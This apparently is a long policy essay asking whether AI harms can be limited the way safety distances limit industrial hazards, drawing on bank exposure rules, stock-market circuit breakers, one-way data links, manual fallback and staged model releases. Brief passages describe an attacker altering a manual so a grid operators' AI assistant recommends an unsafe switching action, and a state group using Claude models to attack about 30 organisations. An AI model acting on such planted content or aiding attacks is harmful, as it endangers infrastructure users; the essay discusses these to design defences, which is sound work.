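People who compare AI with nuclear technology usually have arms control in mind rather than siting. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, have both suggested an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has also cited the IAEA as a guide. Jason Matheny, a former White House official, wanted an AI counterpart to the coded locks on nuclear weapons. The United States shared those locks with the Soviet Union because each side was safer if the other had them.

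Critics answer that nuclear control depends on rare materials. Afina and Lewis note that plutonium and highly enriched uranium leave measurable traces, so inspectors can discover secret work from tiny amounts. AI is software, and its closest equivalent to uranium is the advanced chips that developers use to train and run models. A few companies make most of these chips, but AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that smuggling, foreign competition and more efficient methods all weaken control over them. It adds that even an old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its quality.

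Klyman and Piliero accept more of the comparison, agreeing that chips give governments a physical point of control over who can build the most advanced models. They think this control largely ends once a model exists, because the software is easy to spread. They also see no equivalent in AI of the line between a power station and a bomb factory, since a model that helps design medicines might also help design nerve agents.

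The critics are mostly right about arms control, but their argument does not refute the case for siting rules and emergency planning, which are designed on the assumption that a reactor will exist and may fail. If AI models are as hard to contain as the critics believe, limits on exposure matter more, although distance will rarely be the right way to set them.

Some of the critics' own proposals are exposure limits. Klyman and Piliero recommend learning from the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres by US and Soviet ships operating close together but did not restrict the ships themselves. They also cite the Outer Space Treaty, which lets countries build powerful technology but bans them from stationing nuclear weapons in orbit. Both agreements restrict where or how a country may use something dangerous it already has.

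### How much of the claim survives?

Living far from the data centre where a model runs does not protect a person from its harms, but the claim that AI has no equivalent of a safety distance is too broad. When AI controls a car, a drone or a weapon, the machine mostly harms what is near it, so limiting where it may go can protect people much as a safety distance does.

Even then, the boundary is usually weaker than empty land. The company's software keeps a driverless taxi inside its permitted area, so one bug could make the car dangerous and also let it leave. Physical limits are more dependable, since a drone with ten minutes of battery cannot fly for an hour. Outsiders can at least check some software boundaries, because anyone can photograph a driverless taxi outside its permitted area.

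None of this would help the 40 hospitals unless they disconnected their computers. The attacker, the agent and the victims were already in three different countries, so moving them further apart would not have helped.

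## What must a limit without distance do to count as an equivalent?

More distance would not protect hospitals from an AI agent that attacks over the internet, but another kind of limit might. To count as a substitute for a safety distance, a limit should have the features that make distance useful around a tank or a reactor:

1. It reduces what the hazard can reach even if the hazard's own safeguards fail.
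2. People can measure it.
3. It becomes stricter as the hazard grows.
4. Someone other than the operator sets it or checks it.
5. It resists encroachment, whether by new homes or by growing dependence on the hazard.

A field between a chlorine tank and a town does most of this, but it resists encroachment poorly, because developers usually want the land.

### Which features are essential?

The first feature is essential, because a limit that fails along with the hazard's safeguards is only one more safeguard. Measurement and outside checking are also essential, because an inspector cannot enforce a limit that nobody can measure, and a measurement that only the operator sees does not help the neighbours. Behrens and Özcan compared AI with older industries and found it weak on outside checking.

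The other two features are useful but not essential. A fixed limit still protects people, though it will be too strict for small hazards or too loose for large ones. A limit that erodes over twenty years still protects people for part of that time.

Many real safety distances would arguably fail this test. The American reactor distances of 1962 assumed that the containment building would hold, and Slovak officials seem to have drawn the inner zones around the Slovnaft refinery to avoid existing homes. It would be odd to demand more of AI than of oil refineries, so a limit that mostly has the three essential features should pass.

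A much weaker test would be a mistake, however, because it would let a developer count a model's training to refuse dangerous requests as an exposure limit, when that training is a safeguard inside the hazard. Measures that fail the test can still be well worth having, as inspecting a tank for corrosion is, but they don't provide the separate layer of protection that distance does.

### Limits on what a bank can lose

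Banks already work under an exposure limit that does not depend on distance. In 1931 the textile company Nordwolle defaulted. It was the largest borrower of the German bank Danatbank and owed it the equivalent of 80 percent of the bank's capital. The crisis that followed spread through the German banking system.

The modern rule comes from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that agrees minimum standards for large international banks. Its *Large exposures* limits what a bank may have at stake with any one borrower or trading partner to 25 percent of the bank's core capital, the money that absorbs losses first. The limit is 15 percent between banks whose failure could threaten the whole financial system. A bank with €40 billion of core capital can therefore have at most €10 billion at stake with one ordinary company. If the company fails and repays nothing, the bank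 still has three-quarters of that capital.

The committee calls the rule a backstop. Its main capital rules assume that a bank spreads its lending over a huge number of tiny loans, so they give little protection against one very large default.

The rule has all three essential features. It protects a bank even if its staff have badly misjudged a borrower, it is a percentage that supervisors can check, and the bank does not choose the number. It also resists encroachment, because the limit applies at all times and a bank must report any breach immediately. But unlike a safety distance, which grows with the size of the hazard, the main 25 percent limit grows with the lender's ability to survive a loss.

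A bank could get round a simple limit by lending to ten companies that all depend on one another. The committee therefore treats borrowers as a single borrower if the failure of one would probably cause the others to fail. Two borrowers can count as connected just because they share a main source of funding, if neither could find another.

Supervisors find limits on banks' large exposures hard to enforce. For *Challenges in supervising banks' large exposures*, Pozdyshev, Svoronos and van Zyl (2023) interviewed ten authorities and found that deciding which borrowers are connected takes case-by-case judgment. The authorities lack the staff to check every large exposure, and they usually learn of a breach from the bank itself.

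The collapse of Archegos, a firm that invested one family's fortune, also showed that a limit on each bank's exposure does not measure how much the banks have at stake together. Archegos had built up large bets on a few companies' shares through several banks, and each bank was unaware of the firm's positions with the others. When Archegos defaulted in March 2021, Credit Suisse alone lost $5.5 billion.

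The rule also leaves out some concentrations. It exempts lending to governments and does not restrict where a bank's funding comes from. Several mid-sized American banks failed in March 2023 because they relied on large uninsured deposits and held too many long-term bonds, many of them government bonds.

There is some evidence that the limits reduce the spread of bank failures. Bátiz-Zuk, López-Gallo and colleagues (2016), in *Calibrating limits for large interbank exposures from a system-wide perspective*, simulated failures in Mexico's banking system and found that tighter limits on exposures between its most important banks reduced contagion. But under some assumptions about where banks moved their lending, tighter limits increased it. These results come from a model rather than actual bank failures, but they suggest that a limit can push exposure to where it does more harm.

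### Pausing the stock market

Stock exchanges use time to limit exposure. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell 22.6 percent. US exchanges responded with circuit breakers, which automatically halt all trading after a steep fall. Today trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, a broader index, falls 7 percent in a day, and for another 15 minutes if it falls 13 percent. A fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. The first two halts do not apply in the last 35 minutes of the trading day.

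The halts work whether or not each trading firm's own controls do, and anyone can follow the index. But the original thresholds were fixed in points, so they did not adjust automatically as share prices rose. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021) recounts that the exchanges first set them at falls of 250 and 400 points, which in 1988 meant about 12 and 19 percent. By October 1997, prices were so much higher that a fall of only 4.5 percent stopped trading, even though the exchanges had raised the lower threshold to 350 points.

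In 1998 the exchanges switched to thresholds of 10, 20 and 30 percent. A sudden crash of about 9 percent in May 2010 did not reach the lowest of these, and the exchanges later adopted the present thresholds. This history is a partial answer to the objection that it is too early to put numbers on AI limits, because people can see when a published number is wrong and change it.

The main criticism of trading halts is that they may speed up the selling they are meant to stop, which economists call the magnet effect. Investors cannot sell during a halt, so some sell early as the market nears the threshold. This pushes prices closer to the threshold and gives others a reason to sell too.

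Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a model of this process and compared it with trading data. The data covered trades from 2013 to 2020 in S&P 500 futures, contracts that closely track the index (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*). Price swings grew as the market neared a threshold, and grew faster the closer it came. China introduced a 5 percent threshold in January 2016 and soon abolished the system, after the market reached the threshold on two of the first four days.

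Other evidence counts against a magnet effect. US trading halted four times in March 2020. WFE, the trade body for the world's stock exchanges, found that traders tended to hold back just before these halts and that prices steadied afterwards. The MWCB Working Group, made up of exchanges, the industry's self-regulator and advisers from trading firms, also found no magnet effect. It noted that the index kept falling after each halt but never reached the 13 percent loss that triggers the next one. This pattern is weak evidence, because the dispute is about how fast prices fall before a halt. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices swung more just after trading resumed, but that investors also bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest.

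Trading halts probably help a market settle, but a threshold that is too tight can do harm. A threshold that is reached only in an emergency in one market can be reached almost routinely in another. The S&P 500 fell by 7 percent or more within a day only 16 times between 1962 and early 2021. *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that a fall of more than 8 percent on 6 November 2026 set off South Korea's tenth circuit breaker of that year.

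South Korea also has a milder measure called a sidecar, which pauses computer-driven program trading for five minutes. *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* (Im, 2026) reports that the main Korean index had 49 of these pauses by late September 2026, compared with 26 in the crisis year of 2008. *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) describes two days in July when prices kept falling after the pause until a full halt followed. One weakness is that a sidecar stops only program trading, so individual investors can still sell and futures trading continues.

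People who use or attack AI systems can react to a limit, as traders can, whereas a chlorine cloud moves the same way wherever the safety zone ends. Anyone designing a limit for AI therefore has to consider how people will behave just below it.

### Forty utilities and one model

A limit like the banks' could apply to dependence on AI. Suppose forty electricity and water companies each use an AI model to help run their operations. Each model has a 1 percent chance per year of failing badly enough to stop every company that uses it. If all forty share one model, the expected number of companies stopped each year is:

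1 model × 1/100 × 40 companies = 0.4

Now suppose a regulator allows no model to serve more than 25 percent of the companies, so they use four models, with ten companies each:

4 models × 1/100 × 10 companies = 0.4

The average is the same with or without the cap, but in the worst case, one fault in a shared model stops all forty companies without the cap and only ten with it. The failures are correlated, as they are when several hospitals share one records system.

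The cap makes small failures more common. The chance that at least some companies stop in a given year rises from 1 percent to about 3.9 percent. But harm usually grows faster than the number of companies stopped, because a large failure leaves fewer working companies to lend crews, equipment and power to the others. If the harm grew with the square of the number stopped, the cap would reduce the average yearly harm by about three-quarters. If forty stopped companies were only four times as bad as ten, the cap would not change the average.

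This assumes that the four models fail independently. They may not if their developers trained them on the same faulty data, adapted them from the same original model or run them in the same data centres. The table shows what happens if some of each model's 1 percent risk comes from a shared cause that stops all four at once.

| Arrangement | Average number of companies stopped per year | Yearly chance that more than ten stop | Yearly chance that all forty stop |
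|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 0.4 | 1% | 1% |
| Four independent models | 0.4 | 0.06% | 0.000001% |
| Four models, one-fifth of the risk shared | 0.4 | 0.24% | 0.2% |
| Four models, half of the risk shared | 0.4 | 0.51% | 0.5% |

With independent models, the companies would almost never all stop in the same year. If one-fifth of the risk is shared, they would all stop about once in 500 years, which is still only one-fifth as often as with a single model. If half is shared, they would all stop about once in 200 years, and the cap loses much of its value even though every company still appears to comply.

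The Basel Committee's treatment of connected borrowers suggests a remedy. A regulator could count two AI models as one if they depend on the same supplier and neither could quickly switch to a different supplier. If all four models in the example ran on one cloud service, they would count as a single model serving 100 percent of the companies, far above the cap.

To apply such a rule, a regulator would need to know what each model depends on. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) discuss an AI bill of materials for this purpose, which lists the data, models and services behind an AI system. They warn in *SoK*, their review of AI security in critical infrastructure, that the tools for making these lists are immature, so companies cannot fully trace what they depend on. Each company would also see only its own suppliers, much as each bank saw only its own dealings with Archegos, so somebody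 would have to combine the lists. Pozdyshev and colleagues suggest a similar database of connected borrowers for bank supervisors.

A cap could also force companies to use a worse model. If the fourth model in the example had a 4 percent chance of failing each year, the average number of companies stopped each year would rise from 0.4 to 0.7. The cap would still limit a single model's failure to ten companies, but a regulator would have to decide whether that limit was worth the higher average. It would make sense to require a minimum standard of reliability before counting a model as an alternative.

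### How could anyone measure exposure to AI?

The simplest measure is the number of systems that depend on a model, but it can mislead, as it would have in the CrowdStrike outage. The share of a service that depends on the model is usually a better measure. In the example, ten utilities are a quarter of the companies but might serve 60 percent of the customers, so a cap should limit the share of customers instead of the share of companies.

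For an AI agent, the number of accounts it can reach sets an upper limit on the damage. Its speed determines how much of that damage happens before anyone intervenes. If each action affects a different account:

accounts affected = actions per minute × minutes until someone stops the agent

An agent that changes 20 accounts a minute and runs for half an hour before engineers stop it will affect 600 accounts. Limiting it to two changes a minute would cut that to 60, even if the engineers took just as long to stop it. The speed limit works even if the agent's judgment is poor, as long as the agent can't change the limit.

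Strictly speaking, time to recover measures vulnerability, but the calculation should still include it. Forty utilities that stop for an hour lose 40 hours of service in total, while ten that stop for a week lose 1,680. A regulator who counted only companies would wrongly rank the first failure as worse.

Proposals for measuring these quantities are at an early stage. Thapa and colleagues recommend measuring the time from the start of an AI system's unsafe behaviour until someone has contained it. This includes the minutes people spend checking the alert and approving a response, so a fast alarm that nobody understands would score badly. They also recommend limiting an AI system's "consequence radius", which is very close to a safety distance, but a regulator would still have to choose its unit.

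There is little research behind such measures. Of the 226 sources in the review, 157 dealt with new abilities that AI gives attackers and defenders, and only 23 with failures that spread from one system to another. Thapa and colleagues call the evidence on such failures sparse.

For infrastructure, the share of customers who depend on one model is probably the best place to start. Outsiders can check it against contracts and customer numbers without understanding how the model works.

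### Dependence as encroachment

Exposure to AI can grow without anyone deciding to increase it. A water company might first use a model to summarise maintenance reports, then let it schedule repairs, and later let it adjust the pumps. The employees who could do this work by hand retire, and the company does not replace them. None of these steps looks dangerous, just as no single house near the Toulouse factory made it dangerous.

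Some of this growth is "shadow AI", which Thapa and colleagues describe as tools that employees use without approval, for example to troubleshoot equipment or analyse an incident. If managers do not know about these tools, the company cannot report its dependence on them.

A cap on each model's share of customers would limit how many companies use the same model, but not how heavily each company relies on it. The water company would still count as one user if the time it could manage without the model fell from a month to two hours. A regulator could track that reliance by having each company switch off its model once a year, under safe conditions, and record how long it can maintain normal service.

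The best time to limit this kind of encroachment is early. French authorities found it very expensive to create safety distances after people had built homes near hazardous plants. A water company can pay to train and keep a few employees who know how to run the pumps by hand, but once they have all left, it may have nobody to teach their replacements.

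## Can limits on AI in critical infrastructure do the work of a safety distance?

Critical infrastructure means systems, such as power, water, transport and payments, whose failure would endanger life or basic services. An AI model cannot open a valve it has no connection to, so limiting its connections might protect a water supply much as an empty field protects a town from a chlorine tank. How much protection this gives depends on what each connection allows the model to do.

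### Four levels of integration

A waterworks adds a small dose of chlorine to drinking water to kill germs. Too little lets disease spread, and too much can make people ill. An AI model could take part in this at four levels:

1. Advice: the model recommends a dose, and an operator decides whether to use it.
2. Control: the model changes the dose itself.
3. Safety function: the model watches for a dangerous dose and shuts off the chlorine.
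4. Dependence: the works cannot run without the model, because nobody on the staff can still set the dose by hand.

Bad advice does harm when people follow it, and they often do. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical electricity grid whose operators use an AI assistant that searches manuals and suppliers' notices. An attacker alters one of these documents, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action that looks like normal procedure. The assistant has no access to the switches, but an operator who is short of time and tired of alarms may carry out the action.

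Letting AI control equipment removes even that check. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them.

A safety function matters most when control has already failed, so the two should not fail for the same reason. Suppose the model that sets the dose chooses a dangerous one once in ten years, and a separate shutoff fails to respond one time in 100:

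dangerous doses reaching customers = 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000 per year

If the same model also runs the shutoff, and a fifth of the faults that cause a dangerous dose also disable the shutoff, the rate becomes 1/10 × (1/5 + 4/5 × 1/100) = 0.0208 per year, or about once in 48 years instead of once in 1,000. A simple shutoff without AI avoids most of this shared risk.

Dependence can develop at any of the other levels, even if the model only gives advice.

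### Zones and one-way links

Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. Under IEC 62443, an international series of standards for securing it, companies divide their networks into zones of equipment with similar security needs. Each zone has a target security level, from 1, meant to withstand carelessness, to 4, meant to withstand a well-funded team of specialists. Data may pass between zones only through defined channels, called conduits, where the company can filter and record it. An attacker who gets into the office email has to pass through several conduits to reach the pumps, and these barriers provide some of the protection that distance provides around a tank.

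CISA sorts uses of AI with the Purdue model, an older scheme that divides a company's networks into levels, from 0 (sensors and valves) to 5 (business systems). Specialised predictive models are typically used at levels 0 to 3, in or near the machinery. Large language models, which power chatbots, are typically used at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant.

A company can export that data through a one-way link, often called a data diode. A device on the plant's side sends light signals into an optical fibre, and the receiving device has a light detector but no light source. A model at the far end can read every pressure and flow rate in the plant, but it cannot send a command back through the link. This holds even if an attacker has taken over the model or its training has failed, and it does not depend on correct software settings.

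The link has drawbacks. The sending computer gets no confirmation that its data arrived, so engineers have to add software that repeats or checks each transmission. Suppliers cannot log in through it to repair equipment, and updates have to enter some other way, which leaves an opening for programs like Stuxnet. The link does not keep data secret, and CISA warns that a central store of plant data could help an attacker plan a more precise attack. A person can also carry bad advice back into the plant, as the operator does in the grid example.

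Physical barriers still need upkeep. In 2017 attackers broke into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers had a key switch that could block reprogramming, but someone had left it in the position that allowed changes.

### Conditions, advice and prohibitions

The European Union's AI Act does not ban AI from any part of a waterworks or power station, but it treats some infrastructure AI as high-risk. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. According to Recital 55, they are included because their failure could endanger lives on a large scale. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep records, test its accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it.

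The conditions were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. They will also cover fewer systems than the list suggests. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald on the Commission's draft guidelines, a system falls into the category only if the organisation using it has been designated a critical entity by its government. An identical system at a waterworks without that designation falls outside it. Systems already in use before the deadline are exempt unless their design changes significantly, except that those used by public authorities must comply by August 2030.

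The European Commission's page of examples, *Critical Infrastructure*, shows how narrow the idea of a safety component is. An AI system that adjusts traffic lights to the traffic is high-risk, but one that forecasts imbalances on the electricity grid every 15 minutes is not. The Commission accepts that a malfunction in the forecasting system could affect the grid's stability, but considers the link to any harm indirect. Other examples are hard to tell apart. Software that spots anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as shutdown, but not if it flags anomalies for an operator to check.

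The Act also handles dependence on AI badly. It describes an infrastructure safety component as something the infrastructure could function without, and the Commission compares one such component, a detector of heavy objects on weak bridges, to an emergency button. An optional alarm can therefore be high-risk while a model that the waterworks cannot run without may not be. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, may close part of this gap. It adds that an AI system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, even if its purpose is only convenience or efficiency. But Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* dates these provisions to August 2028.

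The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners goes further than the Act but is voluntary. The nine agencies, from seven countries, write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. They also prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system, which has no standing connection into the plant.

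NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a presentation by a US national energy laboratory, states that North American grid security standards currently allow no cloud service. The standards deal with computer security in general, but they led the laboratory to design its language model for grid operators to run on a utility's own computers, or even on a laptop. This keeps outsiders' servers away from the grid, but the model can still give operators bad advice.

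The best-known limit on AI in any critical system concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the need for human control over the decision to use them, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), the US national security adviser called this the first such statement by the two countries. Sullivan also said that neither country had seemed about to hand the decision to AI, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). The statement therefore required little change from either country, and it includes no inspections or penalties.

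It also leaves AI free to advise. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. A person made that decision, but the outcome depended on his willingness to doubt the system. An officer with ten minutes to decide and a persuasive AI summary might find it harder to doubt the warning.

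| Rule | Status | Effect on AI's connections |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex III | Binding from 2 December 2027 | Sets conditions on safety components |
| Guidance on AI in operational technology, 2025 | Voluntary | Advises one-way or outward-only links and human involvement in control |
| North American grid security standards | Binding | Forbid cloud services, according to NLR |
| US–China statement, 2024 | Political commitment | Rejects AI control of one decision but does not limit advice |

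### How far has AI got?

Most AI in these industries still seems to give advice. *Market Insight*, a summary by the analyst firm Verdantix, says electricity companies' use of AI is growing fast in forecasting and planning but is limited in real-time autonomous control. Energy Central's *Here's how North American utilities are using AI* cites a 2025 survey in which 41 percent of utilities had "fully integrated" AI, analytics and related technology, up from 25 percent a year earlier. But the survey came from Itron, which sells such technology, and the category is broad enough to include ordinary statistics.

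Control rooms are also starting to use language models. OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, a software supplier's account of a 2026 panel, covers early deployments by several organisations, including California's grid operator. New York utilities use AI to predict outages and to find overgrown trees in drone images, according to Utility Dive. The state's regulators said the full extent of its use was unclear.

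Hospitals and banks have adopted AI widely. In a US government survey, 71 percent of hospitals used predictive AI connected to their patient records in 2024, up from 66 percent the year before. The Bank of England and Britain's financial regulator found in 2024 that 75 percent of financial firms used AI, but only 2 percent of uses involved fully autonomous decisions. Figures for water companies are scarcer.

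In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan tested a widely used model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At their hospital it missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, while raising alerts for 18 percent of all patients. Nurses and doctors could still recognise the illness themselves, so they could catch cases the model missed and dismiss false alerts. That protection would weaken if staff came to rely on the alerts.

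Thapa and colleagues' August 2026 review found sparse evidence of AI failures spreading between infrastructure systems. This is only mildly reassuring, since few models have yet controlled anything dangerous. CISA also notes that an AI system's decisions can be difficult to trace, so some failures may never be recorded as AI failures.

### What would operators give up?

Limiting AI to advice leaves staff with the work of carrying it out. In 2016 Google reported that settings recommended by a model from its DeepMind laboratory had cut the energy used to cool its data centres by up to 40 percent. Staff found it too much work to act on the recommendations, so by 2018 Google had let the model adjust the cooling itself. A separate local system checked each change against safety limits, and operators could take back control at any time. Google's experience supports the objection to limiting AI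 to advice, but it also shows how quickly a company can give a model control when its advice is good.

However, many of the gains do not require AI control. In CISA's fictional example, a model predicts a generator's failure 30 days ahead, so it does not need to act on the prediction within seconds. A one-way link would keep almost all of the benefit.

The choice is harder when conditions change faster than people can respond. Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment" for high-risk actions, which means restricting what an AI system can reach and making its actions reversible. A waterworks could let a model adjust the chlorine only between 0.5 and 1 milligram per litre, with a simple controller to enforce the range. If every dose in that range is safe, the model's dosing mistakes cannot poison anyone.

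A ban on AI in safety functions could also lead to deaths. The bridge detector might flag an overloaded lorry that would otherwise go unnoticed. The detector makes the bridge safer as long as the existing weight checks remain, but the owner may later drop those checks to save money.

### Phones, suppliers and outside attackers

An engineer can photograph an alarm screen, ask a chatbot on a phone what to do, and type in the answer. No network diagram shows this connection, and a one-way link does not stop it. Thapa and colleagues recommend giving staff approved tools that keep records, so that they have less reason to use their own. Some unrecorded use will continue, but in those cases the chatbot normally only gives advice, and a person can still refuse a dangerous suggestion.

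Suppliers can add AI without the operator choosing it. Idaho National Laboratory's *Artificial Intelligence in Energy Systems* tracks how suppliers build it into products that monitor the grid, manage outages and coordinate solar panels and batteries. According to CISA, some industrial devices now come with AI that may need an internet connection to work. The agencies advise operators to write contracts that require suppliers to disclose any AI, let it run on site and let the operator switch it off. A national grid company can probably insist on such terms, but a small water company may have to accept whatever the supplier sells.

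Under European law, suppliers may also lack information. McCann FitzGerald notes that an operator need not tell its suppliers that it is a critical entity, so a supplier may not know that its product will count as high-risk. Operators can solve this by asking for high-risk compliance in their purchasing documents.

A more serious objection is that banning AI from a waterworks makes it no safer from outside attackers, who can strike whether or not the plant uses AI. In December 2015, hackers working without AI took over control-room computers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and opened circuit breakers, cutting off power to about 225,000 customers. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude models to attack about 30 organisations. AI carried out most of the operation, but only a few of the attacks succeeded. Thapa and colleagues point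 out that an attack on industrial equipment still requires knowledge of the particular site, though AI reduces the effort.

The best reply is to limit the connection regardless of who or what uses it. A one-way link blocks a command whether it comes from a foreign attacker or the company's own model. A rule that banned AI but left a supplier's remote login open would leave the plant exposed to an attacker using that login, which is a more likely danger than the AI.

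### Running the plant by hand

After the Ukrainian attack, crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and power returned within hours. In November 2023, hackers took over a controller at a water pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and the staff switched to manual operation. Manual fallback is useful because it does not depend on the cause of the trouble. It would have worked just as well in Ukraine if a faulty AI model had opened the breakers.

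Governments have begun to set targets for how long critical infrastructure should be able to run in isolation. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) encourages operators to be able to cut vital control systems off from the internet and other networks for three months while keeping critical services running. CISA (2026) joined the Australians in publishing advice on such isolation in July, and the American programme aims for weeks or months, according to SecurityWeek. Both targets give a measure of dependence on AI, though neither is specifically about it. A company that can keep critical services running through three months of isolation can also run them that long without a cloud-based model.

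Written plans are not enough, as the hospitals near Fukushima found when they had to evacuate. Crowell's *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, a law firm's summary, stresses drills and warns about recovery procedures that rely on a licensing server. A company might disconnect its network and then find that its backup software will not start without contacting its maker. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* advises water utilities to map every connection, including suppliers' remote access, and to keep a printed copy of the plan.

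Staffing is the other constraint. Staffing one post day and night takes 168 hours of work a week, or about five people once leave and training are included. A water company with 12 pumping stations that each need a person on site would need 60 trained people to run them all by hand. If retirements have left only 20, it can run four. A regulator could ask every year how many stations the company can run by hand and check the answer in a drill.

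Some services cannot be run manually. Nobody could approve a country's card payments by hand, and a large power grid needs corrections within seconds. In such cases, CISA suggests reverting to conventional automation, which the operator would have to keep installed and tested. A second AI model is a weaker fallback because it may share the first one's faults.

### How close do these limits come to distance?

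The table applies the five-part test to four of the limits.

| Limit | Works if the model's safeguards fail? | Can outsiders measure it? | Can it tighten as the hazard grows? | Who usually sets it? | Does it resist encroachment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way link | Yes, against commands | Yes, by inspecting the hardware | Yes, by requiring it at more dangerous plants | Operator | Until someone adds another connection |
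| Human approval of each change | Only if the person notices the error | Partly, from records | Yes, by adding a second approver | Operator | Poorly, as trust grows |
| Safety shutoff without AI | Yes | Yes, by testing it | Yes, by requiring greater reliability | Operator, often under safety regulation | Until AI replaces it |
| Tested manual fallback | Yes, after a delay | Yes, in hours of service during a drill | Yes, by requiring longer drills | Operator | Only while drills continue |

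Of the four limits, the one-way link is most like a safety distance. It protects the plant even if everything on the other side has failed, and an inspector can check it without understanding the model. Human approval is the weakest of the four, although politicians and regulators mention it most often.

These limits mainly lack an outsider to set and check them. The agencies that recommend one-way links cannot require them, and under the AI Act the provider of a high-risk infrastructure system normally assesses its own compliance. A regulator could fill this gap with existing technology by listing the most dangerous plants, forbidding any connection that lets an outside model command them, and inspecting the hardware and the fallback drills every year.

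Such a rule would suit waterworks, power stations and chemical plants much better than banks or hospitals. A model that detects card fraud has to block payments within a fraction of a second, so a one-way link would make it useless. For such services, regulators would have to rely more on limiting how many institutions share a model and on testing how long each can manage without it.

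## Can limits on a model's users and uses reduce exposure?

A model's deployment scope is the set of users, uses and places for which its developer makes it available. Limiting who may use a model could protect every waterworks, bank and hospital at once, whereas a one-way link protects a single waterworks. Criminals who cannot reach the model cannot use it against any of them. A narrow scope mainly reduces exposure to misuse and does less about honest mistakes, since an approved company can still pass the model's errors on to its customers.

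### From internal use to downloadable weights

The table lists five kinds of release, from the narrowest reach to the widest.

| Release | Who can use the model | What stays exposed | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's staff and its own AI agents | The developer's systems and products | Yes |
| Vetted organisations | Outside groups that the developer approves | Also whatever those groups and their contractors can reach | Yes, if the model stays on the developer's servers |
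| Staged public release | A group that grows in steps | More people at each step | Yes, on the same condition |
| Public release with blocked uses | Almost anyone | Anyone harmed by a use that the blocks miss | Yes |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with enough computing power | Anyone the model can be used against | No |

Internal use still exposes some outsiders. If employees use the model to write software that the company sells, a fault in that software can reach customers who have never heard of the model. A thief who copied the weights could also make the model available to anyone, however limited its original release.

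Staged release gives a developer time to watch for trouble before it widens access. In February 2019 OpenAI published only a small version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI could have stopped at any stage, but because it released each version as downloadable weights, it could not have recalled the copies people already had.

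Vetting users works much better when they can use a model without getting a copy of it. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week somebody had posted the files on a public forum, and Meta could not get them back.

A developer that runs its model itself can withdraw it quickly. In June 2026 Anthropic, an American AI developer, shut off its newest models for all customers within a day of a government order. Nobody can withdraw a model's weights once people have downloaded them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI. Its developer could make the next model more cautious, but anyone who has GLM-5.2 can keep using it.

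A developer can therefore reconsider a release only before the weights are public. The Chinese company Moonshot offered its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on its own servers on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). If testers had found something alarming in those 12 days, Moonshot could still have kept the weights private.

This permanence can also benefit users. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, praises open models in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) partly because the people who build on them own them. A hospital running a downloaded model can keep using it even if a company or a foreign government later decides to cut off access.

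### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access for defensive use to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

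Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos to security researchers because the model was skilled at finding flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), the developer Simon Willison supported the restriction as necessary. He expected similar abilities to spread before long and thought the industry needed time to prepare.

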